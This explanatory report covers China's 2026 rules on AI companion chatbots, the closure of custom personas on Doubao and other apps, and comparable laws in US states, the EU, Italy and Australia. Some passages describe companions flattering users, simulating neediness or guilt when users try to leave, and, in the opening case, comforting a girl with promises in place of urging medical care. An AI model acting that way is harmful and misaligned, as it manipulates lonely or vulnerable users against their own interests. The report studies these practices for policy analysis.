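The case of 睿睿, a girl about to start her final year of school, shows how hard it would be to draw the line even with a perfect detector. She has a leg condition, and classmates used to insult her. She instructed her AI character never to look down on her. When she mentions her leg, it promises to take her abroad and push her along in the sunset instead of repeatedly urging her to see a doctor. This comforted her when nobody else was available, but it is also a fair example of catering to a user at the possible expense of her health.

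Some users lost agents they had used for creative work rather than companionship. A user in Tianjin surnamed Tang wrote dialogue for her own characters with Doubao's agents. She had heard about the new rules in May but assumed that these agents would remain available. On 1 August she joined other users protesting on the social app Xiaohongshu. Fu also describes many complaints, people deleting the apps in protest, and a campaign urging users to phone the authorities and the companies. Some parents of small children were relieved, according to Just Security.

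The closures were painful for some people, but these accounts can't show how common that was. Reporters tend to look for the most upset users, not those who deleted a neglected character and didn't mind. The startup founder thought most users weren't very attached, because many opened a lot of characters and typed only a line or two, or nothing.

### Maoxiang and the other destinations

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang and let them transfer some data, but not the memory of past conversations. The two apps' servers aren't connected, so a transferred character might have the right name and personality but no information about the user. Tang gave up because of the advertisements and because the AI kept falling out of character. Another user's "energy" in the app ran out after 15 to 20 minutes, and to continue she had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan (about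 $3.70) a month.

This limit interrupts people far sooner than the two-hour prompt in the Measures, but it exists to sell them more time. Maoxiang earned more on Apple devices in China in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app. DT商业观察's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026) attributes this to frequent small purchases and to users who find it hard to leave a character after putting so much time and money into it. Some of Doubao's most attached users may therefore have moved from a free feature to a product that makes money from their attachment.

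It is unclear how many users moved from Doubao to Maoxiang. Maoxiang has had between 1 million and 2 million monthly users for most of its existence, with a peak above 3 million, according to reports published in October. Those reports don't describe a surge after July. Even the peak is about 1 percent of Doubao's audience, so either Doubao had fewer committed persona users than the headlines suggested or most of them went somewhere else.

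TMTPost reported two days after the closure that smaller companies were trying to attract these users. Fu describes people uploading old conversations to other apps, hoping to revive a partner. A postgraduate in Kunming who had once talked to her agent for more than five hours a day recreated him on one platform after another, but every version disappointed her. Users could also turn to foreign chatbots or run a model on their own computers, where they wouldn't get a Chinese provider's notices or crisis calls. None of the users quoted here describes doing this, and there seem to be no figures on how many people do.

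Closing custom personas removes the most obvious companions from an assistant, but people can still confide in the assistant itself. Zhao Jie, the 27-year-old in China Daily's November article, became so dependent on a chatbot that she felt anxious without it and returned to counselling. A doctoral student in the same article is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI, which he uses for study and daily life as well as comfort. The article doesn't mention custom personas in either case.

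### From August to December

People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) reported in August that EVE, MoMood and other companion apps that had stayed open now required real-name registration. Anyone claiming to be an adult had to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some apps also asked for a guardian's details in their minor mode. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at CCID Consulting, expected the rules to raise costs and force some companies out of the market in the short term, but also to push companies to compete on their products instead of on traffic.

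Doubao's deadline for saving conversations passed on 15 October. A week earlier, Tencent had announced the end of Yuanqi, its platform for building agents, which closed on 9 November. 杨 (2026), in *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用*, gives the official reason as a "business adjustment". This is not clearly another companion shutdown, because Yuanqi also supplied agents for companies' customer service and the notice does not link its closure to the Measures.

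On 24 November ByteDance launched Xiaodou, a personal assistant inside Doubao. Caixin's *字节跳动推出个人AI智能体“小豆”* (2026) describes such products as following up everyday tasks without being prompted. Xiaodou combines this with long-term memory, according to ifanr's *豆包加入个人助理之战* (2026). The article warns that the better an assistant knows someone, the harder it becomes to give up.

Memory and initiative also help make a chatbot feel like a companion. Xiaodou presumably falls outside the Measures while it books tickets and tracks parcels. If a user starts telling it about her divorce and it asks the next morning how she slept, ByteDance will face the same problem it had with the English tutors. It can't solve this problem by removing a menu of characters, because memory is central to the product.

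### Effective, excessive or just displacement

The rule was very effective at changing what large companies offer. It led to the removal of custom companions from three of the country's biggest assistants without a single publicly reported fine. It is unclear whether the rule made anyone less dependent. No study seems to have followed Doubao's users before and after the closure, and some of the users interviewed immediately looked for a replacement. Those users are probably the most dependent, so the closure may have worked best on people who were less dependent to begin with.

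The companies' response to the Measures was more excessive than the text itself. Adults lost services that remained legal, and writers and language learners lost tools that the rules were never meant to cover. The companies chose to withdraw these services, though the wording of the Measures made that choice easy. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that she doubts the rules will seriously derail companion services, since companies are working on alternatives. The survival of Maoxiang and Xingye supports her view so far.

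Whether moving users elsewhere is a failure depends on which apps they move to. An adult who leaves Doubao for an app that has checked her age and has an emergency contact on file arguably has the protection the Measures were meant to provide, but she is worse off than before if the new app ignores the rules. Without figures on where people went, it is impossible to tell which outcome was more common.

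Either way, ByteDance and Alibaba could easily have made the loss less sudden by giving users longer notice and a full data export. Tencent gave Yuanqi's users a month's notice, a tool for exporting settings and conversations, and two months after the closure to collect their data. The Measures require advance notice of a closure but set no minimum period. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters.

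## Companion-chatbot rules in other states and countries

At least twelve US states, including New York and Georgia, have a companion-chatbot law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve as they stood on 1 September. All require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most also protect minors from manipulation. Outside the US, governments have mostly relied on broader laws on AI, privacy or online safety. Few of these rules limit how attached an adult may become to a companion, and none seems to require government approval before launch.

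### California's SB 243

California legislators proposed SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Unlike New York's law, the bill doesn't test whether a chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions, so an operator can't escape the law by removing such questions. The definition probably covers a general assistant with a memory, because the bill excludes productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else, and people also ask general assistants about personal matters such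 as divorce.

The law gives adults fairly little protection. An operator must tell them that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. The operator of an app advertised as an AI friend could argue that no reasonable person would be misled. If that argument succeeded, the operator would owe adults no notice, even after seven hours of use.

The crisis protocol covers users of every age. Operators may not run a companion chatbot without one, and they must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, they must also report their number of crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online.

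An operator must tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Limiting these duties to known minors weakens them, because an operator that never asks about age may not know which users are minors.

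California's law differs most from New York's and Georgia's in its private right of action. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A user who wrote about suicide on five evenings and was never referred to a crisis service by the app might claim at least $5,000, if a court counted each evening as a separate violation and accepted that the failures had injured her.

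That is a small sum for a large company, but Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns operators about class actions, which combine many users' claims in one case. One violation for each of 10,000 users would total $10 million. But users who merely missed a notice might struggle to show an injury, so the cases most likely to succeed are those involving serious harm.

### California's second law, for children

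In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned offering minors any companion foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Newsom then promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, while Common Sense Media, the vetoed bill's sponsor, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure.

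Newsom signed the new bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the statute, contains some of the most specific limits anywhere on children's use of companions. From 1 July 2027, these settings apply to users under 18 unless a parent changes them:

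- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- The child can spend no more than two hours a day chatting with one operator's companions.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- The companion doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17.

A teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's can't change any of these settings. China's minor mode must also include time limits, but each provider decides how long they are. The memory setting may matter even more than the time limits, because a companion that doesn't retain Monday's conversation about an exam can't ask on Thursday how it went.

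Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be capable of emotion or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. A companion also may not present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law has no separate limits for adults. But an operator must either establish users' ages, normally from the phone's operating system or app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone. Adults whose age the operator doesn't know may therefore get a one-hour limit.

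Of the American laws, SB 1119 comes closest to China's safety assessment requirement. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, an operator must assess the risks to children, document its methods and take measures to reduce those risks. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted and, if it ran no tests beyond the public ones, explain why. China's Article 23 requires less detail about testing methods. But a Chinese provider must send its report to the provincial CAC office, while the Californian operator keeps its assessment.

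Operators must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, and an operator that launches its first companion after that date needs the audit before launch. The auditor is a private firm that the operator chooses and pays. The attorney general receives a summary but doesn't approve the product. Operators with gross revenue below $500 million a year are exempt until 2032, so until then a small startup could launch with only its own assessment.

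Under California's statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. This is more flexible than news coverage suggests, such as Lecher's statement that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the statute, the operator shouldn't notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. China's Article 13 has no such exception. A later clause of California's statute also lacks the exception. It requires the operator to notify a parent, "if practicable", once it knows that its conversations led a child to serious self-harm.

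Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but without the $1,000 that SB 243 guarantees. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

The two laws also seem to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027, which looks like a drafting mistake. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a delayed start, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January. The replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, operators in California seem to have no duty under the companion laws to remind a 14-year-old to take a break, though the general crisis protocol stays in force.

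### Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but they define companion chatbots differently. The Washington definition quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) is close to California's but omits the phrase about meeting social needs. Oregon repeats New York's three tests almost word for word, so a companion that never asks unprompted emotional questions would fall under Washington's law but not Oregon's. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that broad definitions like Washington's cover general-purpose services such as ChatGPT, which people often use as companions.

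Legislators filed the Washington bill on 31 December 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). Governor Bob Ferguson, who had requested it, signed it on 24 March 2026. The law gives adults more protection than California's does. Operators must give every user a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, and must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. Georgia protects only minors from such claims.

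Washington's rules on manipulation cover only chatbots directed at minors and users the operator knows are minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that passed the House, lists eight techniques that an operator must try to prevent. The list closely resembles Georgia's. Minors also get the notice every hour.

Oregon's bill was introduced on 2 February 2026 and became law on 31 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026). Like California, Oregon requires a notice for adults only where a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human. Its crisis protocol is more demanding than most. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal intent. They must also use clinical expertise to decide what the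 companion does if a user keeps expressing that intent after seeing the hotline number, whereas New York's law requires nothing further after the referral.

When an operator knows or suspects that a user is a minor, Oregon requires it to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating "emotional dependence on the user". This covers a character that acts as if it needs the child, which probably encourages the child to need the character. The operator must also try to prevent rewards meant to maximise time in the app, whether or not they come on a variable (unpredictable) schedule, and simulated loneliness when the child says goodbye.

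Oregon and Washington both let users sue. In Oregon, as in California, an injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act, which lets both individuals and the attorney general sue. According to Mayer Brown, the Washington act sets no minimum damages per violation.

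### The other states

Tobey and colleagues compare twelve laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect in September, and they list Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington as starting in 2027. But Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. Different parts of the Connecticut law may start on different dates, so operators there may have to comply before 2027.

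Companion-chatbot laws vary in scope, and some cover more than companions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business use and other narrow functions. This approach avoids having to decide which conversations count as emotional, but it also means regulating many assistants that nobody uses as a friend.

Connecticut went furthest on minors. It bans operators from offering them a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's vetoed bill was similar. Like Georgia's condition for game characters, this test is hard to pass with a language model, so operators might find it simpler to exclude minors.

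Idaho's SB 1297 passed in early April 2026 and closely follows Nebraska's law, according to Orrick. Whiteboard Advisors (2026), an education consultancy, notes that Idaho leaves enforcement to its attorney general, as Georgia does.

Colorado's law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. Draft rules of 11 August 2026 list what the attorney general would consider when judging those measures, such as whether effective safeguards were available and how well the operator tested, monitored and corrected its product. The draft doesn't set a numerical limit, but operators can use it to see what evidence to collect before anyone complains. Companies in China would probably welcome similar guidance. Comments on the draft closed on 26 October.

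Utah and Maine have chatbot laws but no general companion law. Tobey and colleagues place both among at least eight states with laws solely on mental-health chatbots. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, describes a 2025 Maine law that only required businesses to disclose AI use and a 2026 ban on therapy chatbots. Neither Maine law would stop an ordinary companion chatbot from making a user feel guilty.

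Arizona's governor vetoed a companion-chatbot bill in mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Federal action and the threat to state laws

The US has no federal companion law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. This type of inquiry doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but it can obtain internal metrics, as a lawsuit can. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) links federal investigations of chatbots to the testimony of bereaved parents.

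Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. China's ban is narrower and still allows minors to use some companions. Congress was still considering several chatbot bills in September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues.

The more immediate question for the states is whether Congress will override, or "pre-empt", their laws. President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so supporters of pre-emption need Congress or the courts.

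Three plans emerged in 2026:

- On 4 June, members of both parties in the House proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- Days later, the White House was offering Congress a trade. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that it would accept federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws.
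- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it.

None of these appears to have become law by early December. Their effect on companion-chatbot rules would depend on which state laws they exempt. Trump's order told officials to exempt state child-safety laws from their own pre-emption proposal. If Congress did the same, the rules on flattery and simulated guilt would probably survive, since nearly all of them protect only minors. The notices and crisis protocols for adults would be more likely to be overridden, and adults would then have even less protection under American law than they do now.

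No state companion law lets an official block a launch in advance without going to court, so a federal power to block models would be new in this field. But the Senate draft covers AI models in general, and a model that is safe by most measures can still be used to build a manipulative companion.

### The European Union and Italy

The EU's AI Act has no category for companions, but two of its general rules apply to them. Under one, providers of companions and other chatbots have had to tell users since 2 August 2026 that the product isn't human (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious from the circumstances, so the provider of an app sold as an AI girlfriend may have to give users no more notice in the EU than in California.

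The other rule has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the distortion impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

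Of the foreign rules covered here, this rule is the closest to China's ban on emotional manipulation, but it requires much more proof. Regulators would have a strong case against a companion that pressed a user to spend her rent money on virtual gifts, but a weak one against a companion that begged her to stay every night, because they would have to show that the extra time added up to significant harm. Under Article 19 of China's Measures, Chinese regulators would only need to show that she asked to leave and the app kept talking.

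Loneliness isn't on the EU's list of vulnerabilities either, although a lawyer might try to fit it under "social situation".

In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with younger teenagers allowed to use them with parental consent, but the resolution has no legal force. Classing companions as high-risk under the AI Act would go further, because makers must assess high-risk systems before selling them. Most makers could do the assessment themselves, however, so this would not amount to a licensing requirement.

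Italy acted against a companion chatbot before the AI Act existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis and failing to check ages properly. The fine is well over a hundred times the highest one in China's 2026 Measures. But the fine was for how Luka handled data, and a companion whose users had properly consented could have encouraged just as much dependence without breaking the same rules.

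### Australia and other countries

Australia's rules mention companion chatbots by name. The country's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. They require companion services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, and to check users' ages where the risk warrants it. The codes cover what chatbots say to children and are not meant to address chatbots that persuade adults to spend long hours with them but are otherwise harmless.

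Other national laws cover companion chatbots only through broader rules on AI or online services. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. Japan's 2025 AI law sets general principles but no penalties. Brazil passed a law in 2025 to protect minors on digital services they are likely to use, which could well include companion apps. The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers chatbots mainly where users share material with one another or the bot searches the web, so it does not clearly cover a private conversation with a single character.

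### The rules side by side

The table gives the date of the first known proposal. Where that is uncertain, it gives a date by which the text existed.

| Rule | First proposed | In force | Whom it protects | Limits dependence in adults? | Approval before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 Measures | 27 December 2025 | July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | **Yes** | No, but the provider submits a safety assessment |
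| New York, 2025 provisions | By May 2025 | November 2025 | All users | No | No |
| Georgia, SB 540 | By April 2026 | July 2027 | All users, mainly minors | No general limit | No |
| California, SB 243 | 30 January 2025 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors until 2027 | No | No |
| California, SB 1119 | By August 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | Minors | Only if the operator treats everyone as a child | No, but the operator assesses risks, and large ones need audits from 2029 |
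| Washington, HB 2225 | 31 December 2025 | January 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | No | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2 February 2026 | January 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | No | No |
| US Congress, GUARD Act | October 2025 | Not law | Mainly minors | No | No |
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | In stages from February 2025 | All users | **Partly**: manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No, for most companions |
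| Italy, Replika case | February 2023 (first order) | Fine in 2025 | Users whose data Luka held | No | No |
| Australia, online-safety codes | By September 2025 | March 2026 | Minors | No | No |

Operators must still prepare before launch in states marked "No" in the last column. New York, California, Washington and Oregon forbid operators to offer a companion without a crisis protocol. In the states that require operators to publish the protocol, officials can read it on the day of launch, but no one is required to. A user in crisis may therefore be the first to discover that a protocol doesn't recognise slang for suicide.

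## Whether other governments are following China

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, suggested in August 2026 that Beijing's rules could shape how other governments regulate AI companions. Its article profiles Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student who had spent more than a year building an AI boyfriend in Doubao. *Epidemi af hjertesorg rammer Kina*, a Danish retelling (Madsen, 2026), reports that Su cried every day for a week after ByteDance closed the feature.

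The claim that the Measures could influence other governments is almost impossible to disprove, because it is only about what could happen. It can mean that other governments might copy the wording of the Measures, or that they might adopt only the idea that emotional dependence is a harm to regulate in its own right. Both are more plausible if China was the first to regulate companions, as many news reports have said.

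### Was China first?

The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) calls the Measures "world-first". According to the website Attack of the Fanboy, Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, called the December draft the world's first attempt to regulate AI of this kind.

The dates don't suggest that New York or California followed China. New York's companion provisions took effect on 5 November 2025, as National Law Review notes, three weeks after California's governor signed SB 243. The CAC published its draft on 27 December. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, claims only that the Measures are China's first dedicated rules for these services, and Duball describes China as the latest jurisdiction to act.

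The narrower claim that China had the first national rules is closer to the truth. *4 Things You Need To Know About China’s Crackdown On AI Companions*, from the Malaysian site SAYS, calls the Measures the first "comprehensive national policy" on companion apps. But Australia's national online-safety codes took effect four months earlier, and they cover companion chatbots, though not dependence. So China seems to have the first national rules written only for AI companions, and the first rules anywhere with a general ban on making adults dependent on them.

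Even that doesn't show influence. The CAC's later start also meant that its drafters could read two finished American laws.

### Who copied whom

Copying between legislatures' companion laws is usually easy to see. Georgia and Oregon, for example, use nearly the same three tests as New York. The Future of Privacy Forum expected something like this in 2025, when it wrote that SB 243 might shape other states' measures.

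The companion laws of New York, Georgia, California, Washington and Oregon have no equivalents of China's most distinctive provisions. None of the five requires an operator to call a user's emergency contact over a large financial loss, or to send officials a new safety assessment when an app reaches a million registered users. California's 2026 law limits children to two hours a day by default, and China's Measures require a prompt after two hours of continuous use, but lawmakers could have chosen such a round number independently.

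The timing also makes copying unlikely in several cases. US senators introduced the GUARD Act two months before China published its draft. Washington State's bill appeared four days after the draft, which left hardly any time to base a bill on it. New York and California passed their stricter laws for children after the final Measures came out, so influence was possible, but both laws more closely resemble other American legislation. California's grew out of a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. New York's list of "unsafe" features includes flattery and secrecy, which Georgia's act also covers.

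This comparison can't rule out Chinese influence altogether. An American legislator who took an idea from China would have little reason to say so, and could use the idea without copying the wording.

There is better evidence that China has borrowed from other governments. Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, notes that the Measures closely mirror a California law in places, according to the commentary *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can’t make men listen* (2026). Singer and Sheehan point out that California's SB 243 and China's draft both included notices, break reminders and crisis referrals. They think the overlap might not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI policy specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. They also report that the Character.AI case in Florida often comes up in Chinese policy discussions.

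Some of the shared features are stronger evidence than others that China borrowed from American law. China had required time limits for young gamers long before California legislated on chatbots, so the break reminder could easily have a domestic origin. The list of excluded services is stronger evidence. The December draft had no exclusions, although both American laws already excluded customer-service and productivity tools. By April, the CAC had added similar exclusions. But Chinese companies would presumably have asked for them even without the American laws.

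Chinese proposals for improving the Measures borrow more openly from foreign laws. 董 and 汪 of Xiamen University examine the definitions in California and New York before offering their own. California excludes video-game characters that talk only about the game and avoid high-risk subjects, and the redraft of Article 2 that 董 and 汪 propose has a similar exclusion for games. They also argue for considering more than age when deciding who is vulnerable, drawing on the EU's AI Act and on Vietnam's AI law, which also covers people without legal capacity.

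The clause that 董 and 汪 cite from Vietnam's AI law bans the use of AI to harm people by exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups. This is close to the EU's wording and quite far from China's rules on catering to users and fostering dependence, although one might expect a neighbouring one-party state to look to Beijing first. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, about two weeks before China published its draft.

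董 and 汪 nevertheless hope that a more precise version of the Measures will give the world a "Chinese solution" for emotional AI, and they write that China has a mission to gain a greater say in global AI governance. The government has a similar ambition for AI in general. Two days after the Measures took effect, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would help developing countries build their AI capabilities, according to Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*. His reported remarks concern open-source models and unequal access, not companions. Still, countries that accept Chinese technology and training may also accept Chinese advice on regulation, so they are probably more likely than New York or California to copy the Measures.

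Anyone who relies on English-language news may copy rules stricter than China's. Fox Business writes that companions must pass a government review before release, but providers only have to submit a report. Quartz (2026) writes that companies cannot train models on private conversations, but they can if users consent, and only sensitive information requires separate consent. The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), wrote that the rules ban AI companions for minors, but the ban covers only virtual partners and relatives.

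### Do Chinese apps carry the rules abroad?

Rules can also spread without any government copying them. When a large market has strict rules, companies sometimes find it cheaper to build one product that follows them for the whole world than a separate one for each country. People often call this the Brussels effect, because EU rules on privacy and chemicals have spread this way.

Companion apps are unlikely to spread China's rules abroad, because companies can easily limit compliance to China. MiniMax already runs Xingye for China and Talkie for everywhere else, so it can add a reminder after two hours of use to Xingye and leave it out of Talkie at almost no cost. American companies face even less pressure, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and has no users there to lose.

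China's rules could still affect companions abroad if companies use the same models in both markets. Making a companion less flattering may require changes to its training, and a company may not want to train two versions of a model. If MiniMax made Xingye's characters less agreeable to comply with Article 8, Talkie's characters might become somewhat less agreeable too. The experiments on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues included Talkie, but they date from 2025, before the rules, so they could serve only as a baseline. Repeating them now on both Talkie and Xingye would be an inexpensive way to check whether the change carried over. It might not, because the same experiments found that clingy replies keep people typing, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them where they are allowed.

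California has a much better chance of setting a standard through the market, because many of the companies are based there and American users in different states generally get the same app.

### Dependence as a harm in its own right

Just Security makes the best case for learning from China. It argues that the United States should treat emotional dependency as a separate category of risk, for adults as well as children, and preferably in federal law. It describes China's approach as broader than the American one because China treats sustained emotional interaction as a distinct kind of product, regards dependence as a design risk whatever the user's age and whatever the chatbot says, and assesses that risk before release.

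The argument starts from a gap in American law. A companion that never mentions suicide, never turns sexual and regularly discloses that it is a machine can satisfy most state laws, even if its maker designs it to be as hard as possible to give up. Just Security adds that the problem isn't limited to young people, citing a national survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. The federal government isn't close to addressing it either. After nearly a year, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into seven chatbot companies had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

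Just Security argues that the United States should not replicate the Chinese system, because the two countries' politics, institutions and speech environments differ too much. It recommends that American lawmakers turn the concern about user dependence into design requirements and give an agency the power to enforce them.

Like the Measures, the proposal offers no way to tell harmless comfort from dependency, though Just Security concedes that what harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent. Without a way to tell, an American company would face the uncertainty that seems to have led ByteDance to close even its English tutors.

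State laws on minors suggest a way around this problem. Washington and Georgia require operators to prevent specific techniques, such as simulated guilt when a child tries to leave. An inspector can look for a technique in a transcript without deciding whether the user has become dependent. A legislature could extend such a list to adults and achieve much of what Just Security calls for with far less vagueness. These lists may even help China's standard-writers, who still have to make "excessive catering" measurable, more than Article 8 helps American legislators.

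American states have largely accepted that an AI companion can harm children through attachment alone. They reached that view through lawsuits and the testimony of bereaved parents, so Chinese influence isn't needed to explain it. The idea is much less widely accepted for adults. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation protects adults, but it predates China's Measures and so wasn't based on them.

Singer and Sheehan are more cautious. They see China's direct intervention and California's reliance on lawsuits as parallel experiments, neither yet tested at scale, and want policymakers in both countries to watch the results. They also suggest that liability may work best for ongoing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger-scale threats. Emotional dependence looks like the first kind of harm, so their suggestion, if right, favours California's method for companions. But a harm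 to several million people could also count as a large-scale threat.

Governments will learn little from these rules unless someone measures their effects. Useful evidence would include surveys comparing loneliness and dependence among Doubao's former users with those among similar people who kept their AI companions. Governments that copy China's rules before then would know what the rules are meant to do, but not whether they work.

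### What American speech law would allow

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech, but courts have not resolved whether a companion's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge hearing Megan Garcia's case in Florida let most of it go ahead and was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties have since settled, as Singer and Sheehan note, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

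The ruling is of limited help to regulators because it concerned a private claim over a death, binds no other court, and left the main question open. A statute regulating how warmly any company's chatbot may talk to adults would invite a more direct challenge.

In a letter asking Georgia's governor to veto SB 540, the technology trade group CCIA set out arguments that such a challenge might use. The letter is advocacy, since CCIA's members would have to comply with the law, but several of its arguments rest on recent court decisions.

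The most serious objection for anyone considering China's wording is vagueness. American courts can strike down a law that doesn't tell people what it forbids. CCIA objected that Georgia's bill used the phrase "harmful to minors" without defining it, and cited a March 2026 federal appeals court ruling against a California law with similar wording. That law referred to material detriment to a child's physical health, mental health or well-being, which the court found gave no guidance on how much conduct it covered. Federal judges in Texas and Arkansas have blocked comparable rules.

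China's Article 8 would probably fare worse in an American court, because the Measures don't define "excessive catering" or "emotional dependence." If "detriment to mental health" is too vague in a rule for children, who generally get more protection from American courts, "excessive catering" seems unlikely to be upheld in a rule for adults.

CCIA also argued that Georgia's duties would suppress lawful speech indirectly, because teenagers have a constitutional right to information and a company facing heavy penalties may find it simpler to shut them out than to monitor them. It expected "blunt, exclusionary design choices". Three months later, three Chinese companies made such choices and took lawful services away from adults as well. Opponents of regulation can therefore cite China's experience, but it shows the effect of vague duties combined with a threat to the whole service. A law that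 banned a short list of techniques and gave companies a chance to fix mistakes might not have the same result.

Part of the letter does not apply to the act the governor signed. CCIA objected to parental access to all of a child's interactions, but the act requires tools for managing things like screen time and safety settings. CCIA's objection to the test of whether an operator "reasonably should have known" a user's age still applies. Operators hold different amounts of information about their users, so the test could require quite different things of two companies.

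A rule requiring chatbots to end a conversation when the user asks would be easier to defend. American courts have usually been more willing to accept short factual notices than limits on what a speaker may say, and this rule comes closer to regulating how a product works. An operator could still object that a chatbot's pleas to stay are speech. But because the rule would protect a decision the user has already made, it would be harder to argue that it restricts the user's freedom.

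### Identity cards and app stores

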